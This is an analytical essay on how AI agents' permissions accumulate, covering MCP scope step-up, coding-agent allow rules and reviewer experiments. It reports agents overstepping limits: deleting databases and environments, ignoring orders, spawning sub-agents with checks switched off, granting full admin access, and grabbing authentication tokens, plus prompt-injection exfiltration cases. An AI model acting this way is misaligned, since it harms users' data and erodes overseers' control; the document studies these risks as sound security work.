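The share of permissions an identity uses does not measure how much harm it could do. The coding agent in the five-grant example used all five of its permissions, so it would score 100%, the best possible result, even though a stranger could use it to attack the company's customers. An identity with a thousand permissions, all for reading public documents, would score 1% if it used ten of them, although it poses no threat.

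The score also depends on how long usage is tracked. Microsoft calls an identity inactive if it has used nothing for 90 days, but the 2021 and 2023 reports give no period for the share of permissions used. An engineer may need the right to restore a backup only once in three years. Sinclair and Smith, in *Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control*, describe a power company where anyone in the control room can do anything, because in an emergency staff would have no time to prove who they are. Most of those permissions would look unused in an ordinary quarter. Analyzing a program's code avoids this problem, but it can count a permission as needed when the only code that uses it never runs.

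The share of permissions used can also change when the number on offer changes. Microsoft's count of available permissions rose by 22% in a year, to 51,000, apparently because cloud providers kept adding services. An identity with access to everything receives the new permissions automatically, so its share used falls even if its owner changes nothing. Deleting permissions can raise the share used without removing any dangerous ones. For example, if an account uses 20 of its 2,000 permissions and an administrator deletes 1,000 harmless, unused ones, the share rises from 1% to 2%.

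Unused permissions still matter because anyone who takes over an account can use all of them. The share of its permissions that an account uses gives a rough idea of how many an organisation could remove without interrupting daily work.

### How a total grows when removal is slow

A simple model shows how small grants can add up to a large total. Suppose an account starts with no permissions, gains four each month and loses 2% of its holdings each month. After *n* months it has 200 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ) permissions, or about 43 after one year, 77 after two and 140 after five. Growth slows because the monthly loss rises with the total. The total approaches 200, where the account would lose as many permissions each month as it gains.

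Engineers call this a stock-and-flow model, where the stock is the permissions an account holds and the flows are the permissions it gains and loses. The long-run total equals the number of permissions granted each month divided by the monthly removal rate, so removing 4% a month instead of 2% would halve the total to 100. With no removal, the total would rise by 48 a year indefinitely, as might happen in an agent product that keeps every "always allow" answer.

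Combinations grow faster than the total. The 43 permissions at the end of the first year form 903 pairs, and 200 permissions form 19,900.

The rates in this example are illustrative, since none of the cloud studies measured how quickly accounts gain or lose permissions. The model also assumes that every permission is equally likely to be removed, but administrators probably remove unused ones first. An agent that regularly uses its most dangerous permissions would then keep them, even as its total fell and its records looked better.

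### The same total can have different histories

A second account might receive 55 permissions on its first day and none after that. If it also loses 2% a month, it has about 43 at the end of the year, the same as the account that started with nothing. Someone who measures both accounts only on that day cannot tell that the first is growing toward 200 permissions while the second is shrinking toward zero.

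All the cloud and GitHub measurements above are snapshots of this kind. They show that excess permissions are common, but not that the excess built up through successive approvals. An organisation needs to know where its excess came from, because better first grants would prevent most of it if it was there from the start, but would barely help if it built up through later approvals.

The few clues in the snapshots point mostly to broad grants. The clouds that Microsoft examined in 2023 offered more than 40,000 permissions. An identity gaining four a month would need over 800 years to collect them all, so the super admins almost certainly got theirs through a few very broad roles. The wildcards in the Lambda study also grant hundreds or thousands of permissions in one line. Most of the applications in that study had a single set of permissions for all their functions, so every function received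 whatever any of them needed. On GitHub, a default setting gave workflows write access from the start.

Other cases are ambiguous. Yeboah-Duako and Datta describe a photo application that gave each of its 18 functions seven permissions for an Amazon face-recognition service, although none of its code used the service. The developers may have removed the feature and forgotten to revoke the permissions, which would be a form of drift. Or they may have planned the feature and never built it, in which case the permissions would have been excessive from the start.

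An account can also gain permissions that its owner never requested or approved, because Amazon can update the ready-made policies it maintains. In December 2021, it accidentally added the right to read stored files to a policy that should have let its support service see only descriptions of them.

Researchers could tell some of these histories apart using existing data. The studies above analysed one version of each project, but developers often keep workflow files and Lambda policies in repositories that save earlier versions. Researchers could run the same analysis on each version to see when each permission appeared. Even a full history would not show whether a human reviewed each change, or what the reviewer knew about the permissions already in place.

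### Staff whose access follows them

Studies of company employees provide better evidence that permissions grow gradually, although it is older and less precise. For *Information Risk in Financial Institutions*, a 2007 field study, Sinclair, Smith and colleagues visited retail and investment banks and spent three weeks with the security group of one investment bank. IT professionals joked to the researchers that they could trace a person's career from what that person could access, because access rarely shrank after a promotion or transfer.

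The researchers use the term "toxic combination" for something close to a forbidden combination. To illustrate it, they describe a clerk who writes cheques and is promoted, but keeps permission to write them in order to help at busy times. The new job also lets the clerk edit and delete the records of those cheques, so the clerk could steal money and hide the theft. The researchers don't say that they saw this happen.

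At the banks, new and transferred employees commonly requested a copy of the access of "the most well-endowed person in the department". That person might have gathered permissions over ten years, and the newcomer got them all on the first day. Because the two then had identical access, a snapshot would not show whose excess permissions had accumulated slowly and whose had come from a single broad grant. A team that creates a new agent by copying an old agent's role could pass on the old agent's accumulated permissions in the same way.

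If accounts gain permissions faster than they lose them, older accounts should have more. *Is Perfect Access Control Possible?* (2009), by the security writer Bruce Schneier, reports that a researcher named Johnson could predict how long employees had worked at large formal organisations from how much access they had. This is the most direct sign of accumulation in these sources, because it links access to time. But long-serving employees also tend to have more senior jobs, which may require more access, so the link does not show how much of the growth was excess. Schneier does not give the sample size or the accuracy of the predictions.

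Schneier also cites Johnson's estimate that 50% to 90% of employees in large organisations have more access than they need. The bank study, which has an M. Eric Johnson among its authors, gives the same range for a narrower group. People had told the researchers of cases in which 50% to 90% of those with access to a particular store of data also had old access they no longer needed. If the two figures have the same origin, a remark about selected cases has become an estimate for large organisations in general.

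Better data may be hard to get. Sinclair and Smith found that even attributable anecdotes were difficult to gather, because people and companies can suffer for admitting that they break their own rules. They believe excess access is common, based on conversations with practitioners in finance, medicine and other industries. Some of their cases involve no accumulation. Several medical institutions let every clinician see every patient's records, because working out who needs what is complex and wrongly refusing access could kill a patient.

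### What a periodic access review removes

The bank study also describes one investment bank's review of its employees' access to applications covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting. Employees first gave up access they knew they did not need, and their managers then checked the rest. The review cut most employees' active permissions by 30% to 50%. In the first stage, employees gave up 15% of their access to whole applications, more than the bank's staff had expected. Employees knew their managers would check next, and some told the technology staff they did not want to worry about access they had no use for.

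A cut of that size slows accumulation but leaves many permissions in place. Suppose an account gains four permissions a month and loses some only in a yearly review. If each review removes half, the account eventually has 48 permissions just after a review and 96 just before the next. If each review removes 30%, the range is 112 to 160. Real reviews might do better or worse, because the bank's figures describe a single review and the researchers did not measure how quickly access grew back.

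The review also removed permissions that people needed. Some employees did not recognise a permission from its description, or did not know which application a button on their screen opened. Others gave up an application without realising that another depended on it. After such mistakes, staff have a reason to keep any permission they are unsure about, and the person managing an agent may be even less certain which permissions its tasks need. Microsoft's proposal to trim permissions automatically based on past use would spare employees from interpreting confusing descriptions, but it could still remove a permission that an employee needs only once a year.

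The review was made harder by the number of permissions. Each employee had hundreds, so a supervisor might have had to check thousands. The bank also changed during the review. One group of 3,000 people had 1,000 changes to its structure in a few months, and in another group 158 people changed jobs within weeks. The bank could finish only by working from a saved copy of its records, which it updated a few times. Any access gained after the last update would not have been reviewed.

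The bank also could not tell how much safer the review had made it. A staff member told the researchers that removing twice as many permissions from one employee as from another did not show that the first employee's risk had fallen twice as far. Managers had checked whether each person's access suited their job. The bank's main result was the percentage of permissions removed, which would be the same whether the review had broken up every toxic combination or none.

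## How agents' permissions grow in products now in use

Snapshots of cloud accounts show how much access has accumulated, but not how it accumulated. Agent products show more of that process because their makers document what happens when an agent needs a permission it doesn't have. In the products described here, adding a permission is usually quick, but removing one is a separate task that nobody is required to do.

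### Tokens that collect scopes

The Model Context Protocol standard divides authorization among three programs. The client is the part of the agent product that calls tools. The server offers the tools and checks the client's access token. An authorization server, which may belong to another organisation, prompts the user for consent and issues the token.

The standard's current rules, in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), date from 28 July 2026. They describe a procedure called step-up for a client whose token lacks a scope:

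1. The client calls a tool and the server refuses, naming the scopes that the call requires.
2. The client combines those scopes with all the scopes it has requested before.
3. The client sends the combined list to the authorization server, which asks the user to consent if necessary and issues a new token.
4. The client repeats the call with the new token, which carries both the old scopes and the new ones.

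Suppose an agent with permission to read a company's file store tries to save a document there. The server replies that saving requires a write scope, and the client requests read and write scopes together. Because the procedure has no step for giving a scope back, the agent can then write to the file store for as long as the client keeps renewing that access, even if it never saves another document.

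The second step exists because of a practical fault. Staged consent entered the standard in November 2025, according to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes (2025). Soormally's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a test of it at WunderGraph, a software company, with the protocol's official example client. The test server had one tool for reading employee records and another for changing them, and each required its own scope. The client could read records, but when it tried to change one, a browser window asking for consent opened again and again.

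The client had replaced its old scope with the new one instead of adding to it. Its new token let it write but not read, so its next read failed. The client then requested only the read scope, lost the write scope, and repeated the cycle.

The problem was partly due to the rules at the time, under which servers were expected to list the scopes a client already had along with the missing one. Under the older web standard on which the protocol is built, servers list only the scopes the requested resource needs. Soormally proposed that servers describe the operation and clients keep track of the scopes they have gathered. The July 2026 revision adopts this approach: "Scope accumulation across operations is a client-side responsibility." The Model Context Protocol draft now on the official site keeps this rule.

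The faulty client never held both scopes at once, which accidentally limited its access. Nobody could have kept that behaviour, since ordinary tasks switch between reading and writing all the time. Soormally also wanted step-up to reduce access. The usual alternative is a token that carries every scope from the start, and an agent that gathers scopes only when it needs them will never hold more than that. The union rule is therefore a sensible repair, but it means a token normally grows and never shrinks.

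According to a passage on choosing scopes, clients should include scopes that users have previously granted, but the step-up procedure refers to scopes that the client has previously requested. If a user once refused a scope, a client following the procedure literally would request it again the next time it needed a different one.

Step-up could also help with oversight, because the client requests the whole combined list of scopes and the authorization server could show that list to the user. The standard leaves the design of authorization servers open, so a consent screen might display every scope or only the newest one. Even a complete list would cover just one tool server, since each request has to name the server that the token is for. If an agent reads customer records through one server and sends email through another, it holds two tokens, and its user would have seen two separate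 lists, neither of which contains the forbidden pair.

Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, points out that each expansion of an agent's permissions creates a separate record for auditors. But the protocol only establishes that a grant is valid, so another part of the system has to check whether the agent should have requested it. The user consents once, and the agent may rely on that consent hundreds of calls later for something the user didn't foresee.

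A permission can outlast a short-lived access token, because a client can use a second credential, called a refresh token, to get a new access token without going back to the user. The July revision of MCP explains how clients can request refresh tokens. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) connects refresh tokens with agents that keep working long after the user has left.

Not every product works this way. The standard makes authorization optional and recommends step-up without requiring it. In a bug report titled *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, a user of the coding tool Cursor wrote that the tool displayed the insufficient-scope error but offered no way to consent within the session. The user apparently had to log out and start again. Developers who expect this trouble have a reason to request every scope at the start. All of this evidence covers how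 the software is designed to behave. It doesn't show how many scopes real tokens have gained, or how many of those the agents still need.

### Approvals that turn into rules

Coding agents also gain permissions when users tell them to stop asking for approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works largely through the shell, a text interface that can do nearly anything the user's account can. Users can save an allow rule, which lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking.

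Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the best available figures on how common these rules are. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a shell allow rule by hand. That share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

Many of the rules were extremely broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed every shell command and another 43% had a rule allowing an interpreter, a program that runs code in a language such as Python. Anthropic considers the two kinds of rule essentially equivalent. A user who is tired of approving the same Python test might allow all commands that begin with "python". The agent can then write and run any Python program, including one that deletes the user's files or sends them to a stranger.

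Anthropic does not say whether the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, 48% of active users had a rule that allows any code, which is nearly all of the 49.5% who had any rule. If they are shares of users with a rule, about 24% of active users had a rule that allows any code.

The growth figure is weaker evidence of privilege drift than it looks because it counts users with at least one rule. Someone with a single rule and someone with fifty count the same. The share could rise because established users save their first rule, or because new users copy a colleague's settings. Anthropic would have to follow the same users for months, and record how often they delete rules, to show that permissions build up. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* does report that experienced users auto-approve about twice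 as often as new ones. But this compares different people, and the experienced ones also interrupt the agent more often, so they may be supervising it in another way.

Anthropic also had a reason to choose striking numbers, since it published the allow-rule figures to argue that automated checks should replace most manual approvals. But the figures come from records of actual use, which makes them more informative than a survey. In the same announcement, Anthropic reported that 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used a mode that skips all permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode. Skipping all prompts isn't drift, because it grants everything in one step, but the 62% figure doesn't separate users who did this from those who only clicked "don't ask again".

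Other products offer similar shortcuts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after a user had asked it to replace one word in one file. Codex displayed a dense line of shell code and offered to stop asking about "sed -i", a command that edits files in place. Codex matches saved rules against the beginning of a command, so accepting the offer would presumably approve later edits to quite different files as well as the one-word change.

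Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent was running, and 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders. They conclude that "always allow" clicks only widen those boundaries, and that none of the products has a principled way to shrink them. Users can still delete an "always allow" rule by hand, but they have to remember that it exists. This position paper compares product features, which supports the claim about design, but it does not measure how many rules people accumulate.

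A rule can also give an agent more access than its wording suggests. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, was allowed to contact a list of internet addresses that included Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to function. An outside report showed that hidden instructions in a user's file could make Claude upload other files through that approved address to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic concluded that allowing an address means allowing every function available there. It now blocks requests that don't carry the session's own credential. Anthropic also warns that the operator of a remote tool can change what the tool does after a user has approved it.

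Anthropic's main response to over-broad rules is auto mode, in which a classifier model checks each proposed action and blocks those it rates as too risky. Anthropic made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. Saved rules normally apply before the classifier checks an action, but auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, so the classifier also checks the commands they would have allowed. The rules remain in the user's settings file and take effect again when the user switches to another mode.

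This deals with the most dangerous individual rules while auto mode is on. It does less about accumulation, because narrower rules still let commands skip the classifier. Someone could save twenty rules that are each harmless but together form a forbidden combination. Auto mode tests how broad each rule is, but Anthropic's description doesn't suggest that it also tests what the rules allow together.

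### Grants made to clear an error

In a company's cloud account, an agent often gets a new permission after an error. The agent tries to read a store of files, the cloud service denies the request, and the task stops. An engineer who wants the task finished adds the missing permission to the agent's role. Once the agent succeeds, nobody has any reason to look at the role again.

*AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), lists this habit as a common mistake. Teams expand an agent's permissions after access errors without investigating whether the agent should have been requesting that access, and they accumulate what AWS calls "reactive grants that are never revoked". AWS gives no counts and names no customers, and neither does Microsoft in its account of the agent that began as a "Reader".

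An access error is poor evidence that an agent needs a permission, because it shows only that the agent tried to do something. The agent may have misunderstood the task, chosen a plan that requires more access than another plan, or followed an instruction that an attacker planted. If an engineer responds to every access error by granting the missing permission, the agent ends up with whatever access it tries to use.

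AWS recommends temporary credentials that expire after 15 to 60 minutes, and quarterly reviews for drift. Both help, but a reactive grant could survive them. Each temporary credential draws on the agent's role, so once someone adds a permission to the role, it can reappear in every credential issued afterwards. To prevent this, a team has to limit each credential to what the task requires, as AWS also advises. For the review, AWS suggests a tool that infers which permissions an agent needs from its past activity. If the agent uses its extra permission every week, the tool will classify that permission as needed.

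A similar pressure exists on personal computers, where some products run an agent's commands in a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits which files they can touch. Sandboxes often block legitimate work such as running tests, and several products then offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found 41 public reports of sandboxes that either blocked too much or left valuable files exposed. They argue that repeated offers to leave the sandbox push users to turn it off permanently.

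Industry surveys suggest that organisations are also removing approval steps. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent said they now let AI take decisions and actions that would have required human approval a year earlier, and 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Zorz also cites a vice-president at Illumio, a security company, who says that organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better but rarely do.

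These answers rely on managers' memories and on a loose question about AI in general. They also describe less supervision rather than more permissions, though an organisation can easily have both. About a quarter of respondents had seen an agent connect to a system without security approval, but that is a problem of missing approvals rather than privilege drift.

### Growth inside Anthropic

Anthropic writes in *How we contain Claude across products* that a year earlier it would have rejected "out of hand" the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. That level of access is now routine, and Anthropic says its developers are more productive as a result.

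This is unusually direct evidence on one part of the question, because the company says it would have refused at the start what it accepts today. However, it is not a clear case of privilege drift, because Anthropic presents the change as a deliberate trade. It says better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the damage a failure could do keeps growing as models gain abilities and access. If the safeguards are that much better, the earlier refusal and the present approval could both be correct. The company does not describe how the access grew from one grant to the next, or say whether anyone ever approved the total.

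Two near misses show how much individual agents could affect. In one, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. In the other, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. Anthropic says auto mode blocked both actions. The second incident shows that an agent setting up access for other people can grant more than was requested.

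Access of this kind is central to the argument in Anthropic's risk reports. The threat model in the April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview is that a model with "access to powerful affordances within an organization" might use that access to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions. A February report states that Claude Opus 4.6 was the model most used inside Anthropic, which relied on it heavily for coding and generating data. According to NDTV, Anthropic also reported that month that Opus 4.6 had shown "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal trials. An agent that collects credentials for itself can expand its access without an approved grant.

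According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has extended its checks on past activity to most internal use of its frontier agents and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. This monitoring shows what agents did with their access, but to judge how much they could do, an outsider would need a list of the systems they can reach, preferably several lists from different dates.

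At least one outsider has asked for that information. In August 2026, US Representative Casar led a demand for details about security incidents at Anthropic. In a follow-up letter, his office complained that the company had not fully answered some questions, apparently including which internal systems a compromised model could reach. Anthropic may have a good reason to keep a detailed list private, since it would help an attacker. It could still publish a rough measure, such as how many agents can change permissions or deploy code and how that number has changed over a year.

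### Whether the growth has caused harm

An agent's permissions can grow for months without causing harm, and an agent can do great damage using only the access it received on its first day. Two collections of incidents are large enough to search for cases in which the growth itself led to harm.

Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing access to files. The reports covered 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label the full set, and then reviewed its work. They concluded that failures of user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the reports. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision,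 with some reports involving both.

Those 105 reports show that approvals often fail to protect people, but they contain little evidence of how permissions accumulate. Many of the 80 users had switched on a mode that approves everything, which is a single broad grant. A bad approval prompt can cause harm on the first day, as when a user approves a routine-looking setup script without seeing the code inside it. The researchers recorded what went wrong in each failure but did not trace how the agent's permissions had changed beforehand.

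In one of their cases, a Cursor user turned off a protection against deleting files so that the agent could clean up duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. This comes closer to the pattern of small grants leading to harm, because the user widened the agent's permissions for a limited purpose and the wider permission contributed to the loss. But the user made one change rather than a series, and a single user's report is weak evidence for any general claim.

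*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of systems. It sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into twelve kinds of failure, and an incident can belong to more than one. The category "accumulated behavioral drift" contains 56 incidents and concerns changes in how a system behaves, rather than in what it is allowed to do. In one example, Claude ran a small office shop and needed no new permissions to keep lowering its prices as customers talked it down over three weeks, until the business went broke.

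The category "overextension of delegated authority" is more relevant, with 44 incidents. It covers permissions or decisions that people delegated for one purpose and that later extended to other activities. In 28 of these incidents, the agent had a high degree of autonomy. But the category is broader than privilege drift, because it includes grants that stayed the same while circumstances changed. For example, without being granted any new permissions, Microsoft's Copilot kept returning saved content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them.

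The best-known case in the category involves Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In December 2025 an engineer assigned it to fix a bug, and it inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, which took an AWS service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The inherited access was too broad, but the agent received it all at once rather than through a series of small grants.

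Wang, Zhu and colleagues also describe how a Cursor agent deleted the main database and backups of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds. The agent used a token that someone had issued for managing internet domains but that could also delete production data. As with the broad GitHub token, a narrower token would have prevented the loss.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from the security blog ai.rud.is, describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off. Nobody was monitoring the agents, and the company discovered what was happening only when one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. The company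 now has controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks.

| Incident | Source of the access | Evidence of growth beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro's outage in mainland China | An engineer's elevated access, which the agent inherited | None; the access came in one step |
| Deletion of the PocketOS database | A token for managing domains that could also delete data | None; one token was too broad |
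| Deleted jobs at Anthropic | Old instructions that switched off permission checks | An old setting stayed in use; no series of grants |
| Deletion of 90% of a Cursor user's project | A protection that the user had switched off for a clean-up | One widening before the loss |

Researchers can also attribute the same incident to different causes. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a business founder's live database. Wang, Li and Tian attribute this to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to live systems during development work. Wang, Zhu and colleagues cite it as an example of insufficient control, because the agent ignored an explicit order to change nothing. Both explanations can be true, and neither includes permissions that built up over time.

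None of these cases shows harm from a long series of small approved grants. But the databases are badly suited to finding such harm, so its absence is weaker evidence against the danger than it might appear. Wang, Zhu and colleagues warn that their counts describe what people reported, not how often each failure happens. They also found that incident reports rarely document approval requirements, or how widely an agent could act, consistently enough to compare. A reporter who learns which credential an agent used to delete a database may never ask when or why each permission on it was added. Readers could tell a slow accumulation from a careless first grant only if the report gave the date, reason and approver for every permission the agent used.

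## Whether reviewers notice and whether agents take more than they need

Incident reports rarely show whether the person who approved a step was paying attention, or whether the agent needed the access it used. Researchers studied both questions in experiments in 2026. Most involved one bad request at a time, so they show how well a single check works, which is only part of the problem when permissions build up.

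### People who approve one prompt at a time

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how well people review a coding agent's requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

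Adding human review to auto mode would have made little difference. Auto mode stopped 937 commands and missed 116. The testers caught six of those it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random, so the testers' decline may not be due to fatigue, the obvious explanation. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

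Anthropic was testing its own product, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the same sessions. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a rate of 0.4% for wrongly blocked actions in an earlier test on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, which suggests that auto mode was not just refusing everything. The testers also had little to lose in an environment built for the study, and developers might look harder when their own files are at risk. But these commands were obviously dangerous on their own, and a grant that is dangerous only because of earlier grants should be harder to spot.

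In Anthropic's usage records, Claude Code users reject 3% of single permission prompts but 39% of plans, in which the agent describes how it intends to carry out a whole task. If people judge a whole better than its parts, an organisation could limit privilege drift by showing reviewers an agent's total permissions.

The two percentages don't establish that, because plans may be flawed more often. If 3% of prompts and 39% of plans deserved rejection, users could be judging both perfectly. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for changes before any work has started, whereas a prompt interrupts a job already under way. To compare the two fairly, someone would have to plant equally serious faults in plans and in prompts. A plan also lists the steps an agent intends to take, not the permissions it holds, so a user could read one closely without learning that the agent can edit alert rules.

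Software practitioners' accounts of their own habits fit the low rejection rate for prompts. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so they probably pay less attention than they reported.

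The survey is more useful as evidence of how practitioners decide. Of those surveyed, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access, and 81.3% were more willing when the access had clear bounds. Both criteria apply to each request in isolation, and the coding agent's week 3 request to read the private code would have met them. And 57.0% were more willing to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted from experience or reputation. If trust grows with experience, reviewers will become less careful during the same months an agent is collecting permissions.

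### People who write their own rules

If people tire of prompts, they could decide in advance which actions to allow. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent attempted 18 actions involving email, travel, payments and files. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages, went beyond them.

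Yan compared three ways of deciding:

- 34 people approved or refused every action.
- 44 people had help from a model, which let eight actions through and sent them the other ten, including all seven that went too far.
- 35 people wrote four standing rules before the day began, about spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. They set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never".

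The people who wrote rules blocked 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% for those who decided every action and 54% for those who had a model's help. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference between the rule-writers and the people who decided every action was still statistically significant, but the difference between the rule-writers and the model-assisted group was not. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, but found a similar pattern after excluding them.

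The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which sent the decision back to them during the day. Across all the participants who wrote rules, the agent attempted 245 overreaching actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 produced prompts, and participants approved 133 of them, which accounts for most of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Yan argues that "ask" looks like a cautious middle option but only postpones the decision.

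This explains where the protection failed, but not why the rule-writers were so lenient when prompted. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% among people who decided everything. Some of that gap must come from selection, because anyone who felt strongly could choose "never" and would then see no prompt. But even if the rule-writers had refused every action that their rules settled without asking, their 133 approvals would still be 54% of all 245 actions. Perhaps people who have written rules feel that they have already been careful, but Yan's data can't show whether that is the reason.

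Rule-writers sometimes approved actions they had ruled out at the outset. Before the simulated day, participants said how an assistant should handle some example actions. In 56 cases, a rule-writer had said "never" to an overreaching action and later received a prompt for it, and they approved 24 of these. Changing one's mind is not always a mistake, since a request can look more reasonable in context, but it makes a later approval weak evidence of what someone would have accepted beforehand. However, participants only had to judge single actions, not their combined total.

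Narrower rules might let users settle more decisions permanently. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConLeash, which lets a user permanently allow an agent to search one folder, for example, instead of allowing the search tool everywhere. In a trial, 16 participants chose "always allow" for 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary whole-tool permissions. Granting more permanent permissions could still be safer, because each covers less and ConLeash prompts the user again when the agent goes outside it. However, the trial measured which options people chose and preferred, and the researchers don't report how many dangerous requests participants refused.

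Permissions can also grow in ConLeash. If a user permanently allows an agent to read two files in a project, ConLeash can merge those grants into one that covers the project's other non-sensitive files. Each merge reduces the number of prompts and may be sensible, but a long series of them could extend an agent's access from one file to most of a drive, unless the user has also written a fixed prohibition, which ConLeash enforces regardless of later approvals.

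### A permitted step that completes a forbidden task

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the problem of accumulation. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A vendor's note contains hidden instructions that lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. It is allowed to use the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. The request is forbidden only because of how the agent made the file.

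The researchers call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, by contrast, is visible in the request itself, for example when the agent proposes to send money to a prohibited recipient.

Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half about harmless requests and half about violations. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and took up to 12 steps. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces, with 20 people per interface. The first showed a short description of the next action. The second added the action's exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, the researchers' own Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but put their combined effect in one statement above the decision buttons. For the invoices, reviewers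 read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. They still had to decide whether that broke the restriction.

| What the reviewer saw | Violations approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
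| Details, restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Reviewers received the restriction and the log together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing the history from the effect of being reminded of the rule. Organising the facts in a ledger may have helped further. After adjustment, the ledger reduced approved violations by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

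Even with the whole history on the screen, reviewers approved cumulative violations more often than local ones. Reviewers with the log approved 29 of 80 cumulative violations and 10 of 40 local ones, while those with the ledger approved 22 of 80 and 7 of 40. When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, each group approved 7 of 30, so the ledger made no difference in the cases that most resemble a long chain of grants.

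Hossain and colleagues don't give this breakdown for the simplest interface, although most products use something like it. A rough calculation suggests that reviewers using it had some clues. If the 80 cumulative violations had looked just like harmless requests, reviewers would have approved about 73 of them, but they approved only 66 violations of both kinds combined. Some descriptions may have hinted at the violations, or reviewers may have become suspicious because half of the requests were bad.

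The high proportion of dangerous requests is the study's main weakness as a guide to daily work. A developer who sees one dangerous request in several hundred will not check each one as carefully as a volunteer who sees six in twenty minutes. The volunteers were also unpaid recruits from social media rather than professional reviewers, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance. The more informative screens also take longer to review. At the median times in the table, 50 decisions would take about 14 minutes with short descriptions and 28 with the ledger, so people would be tempted to skim.

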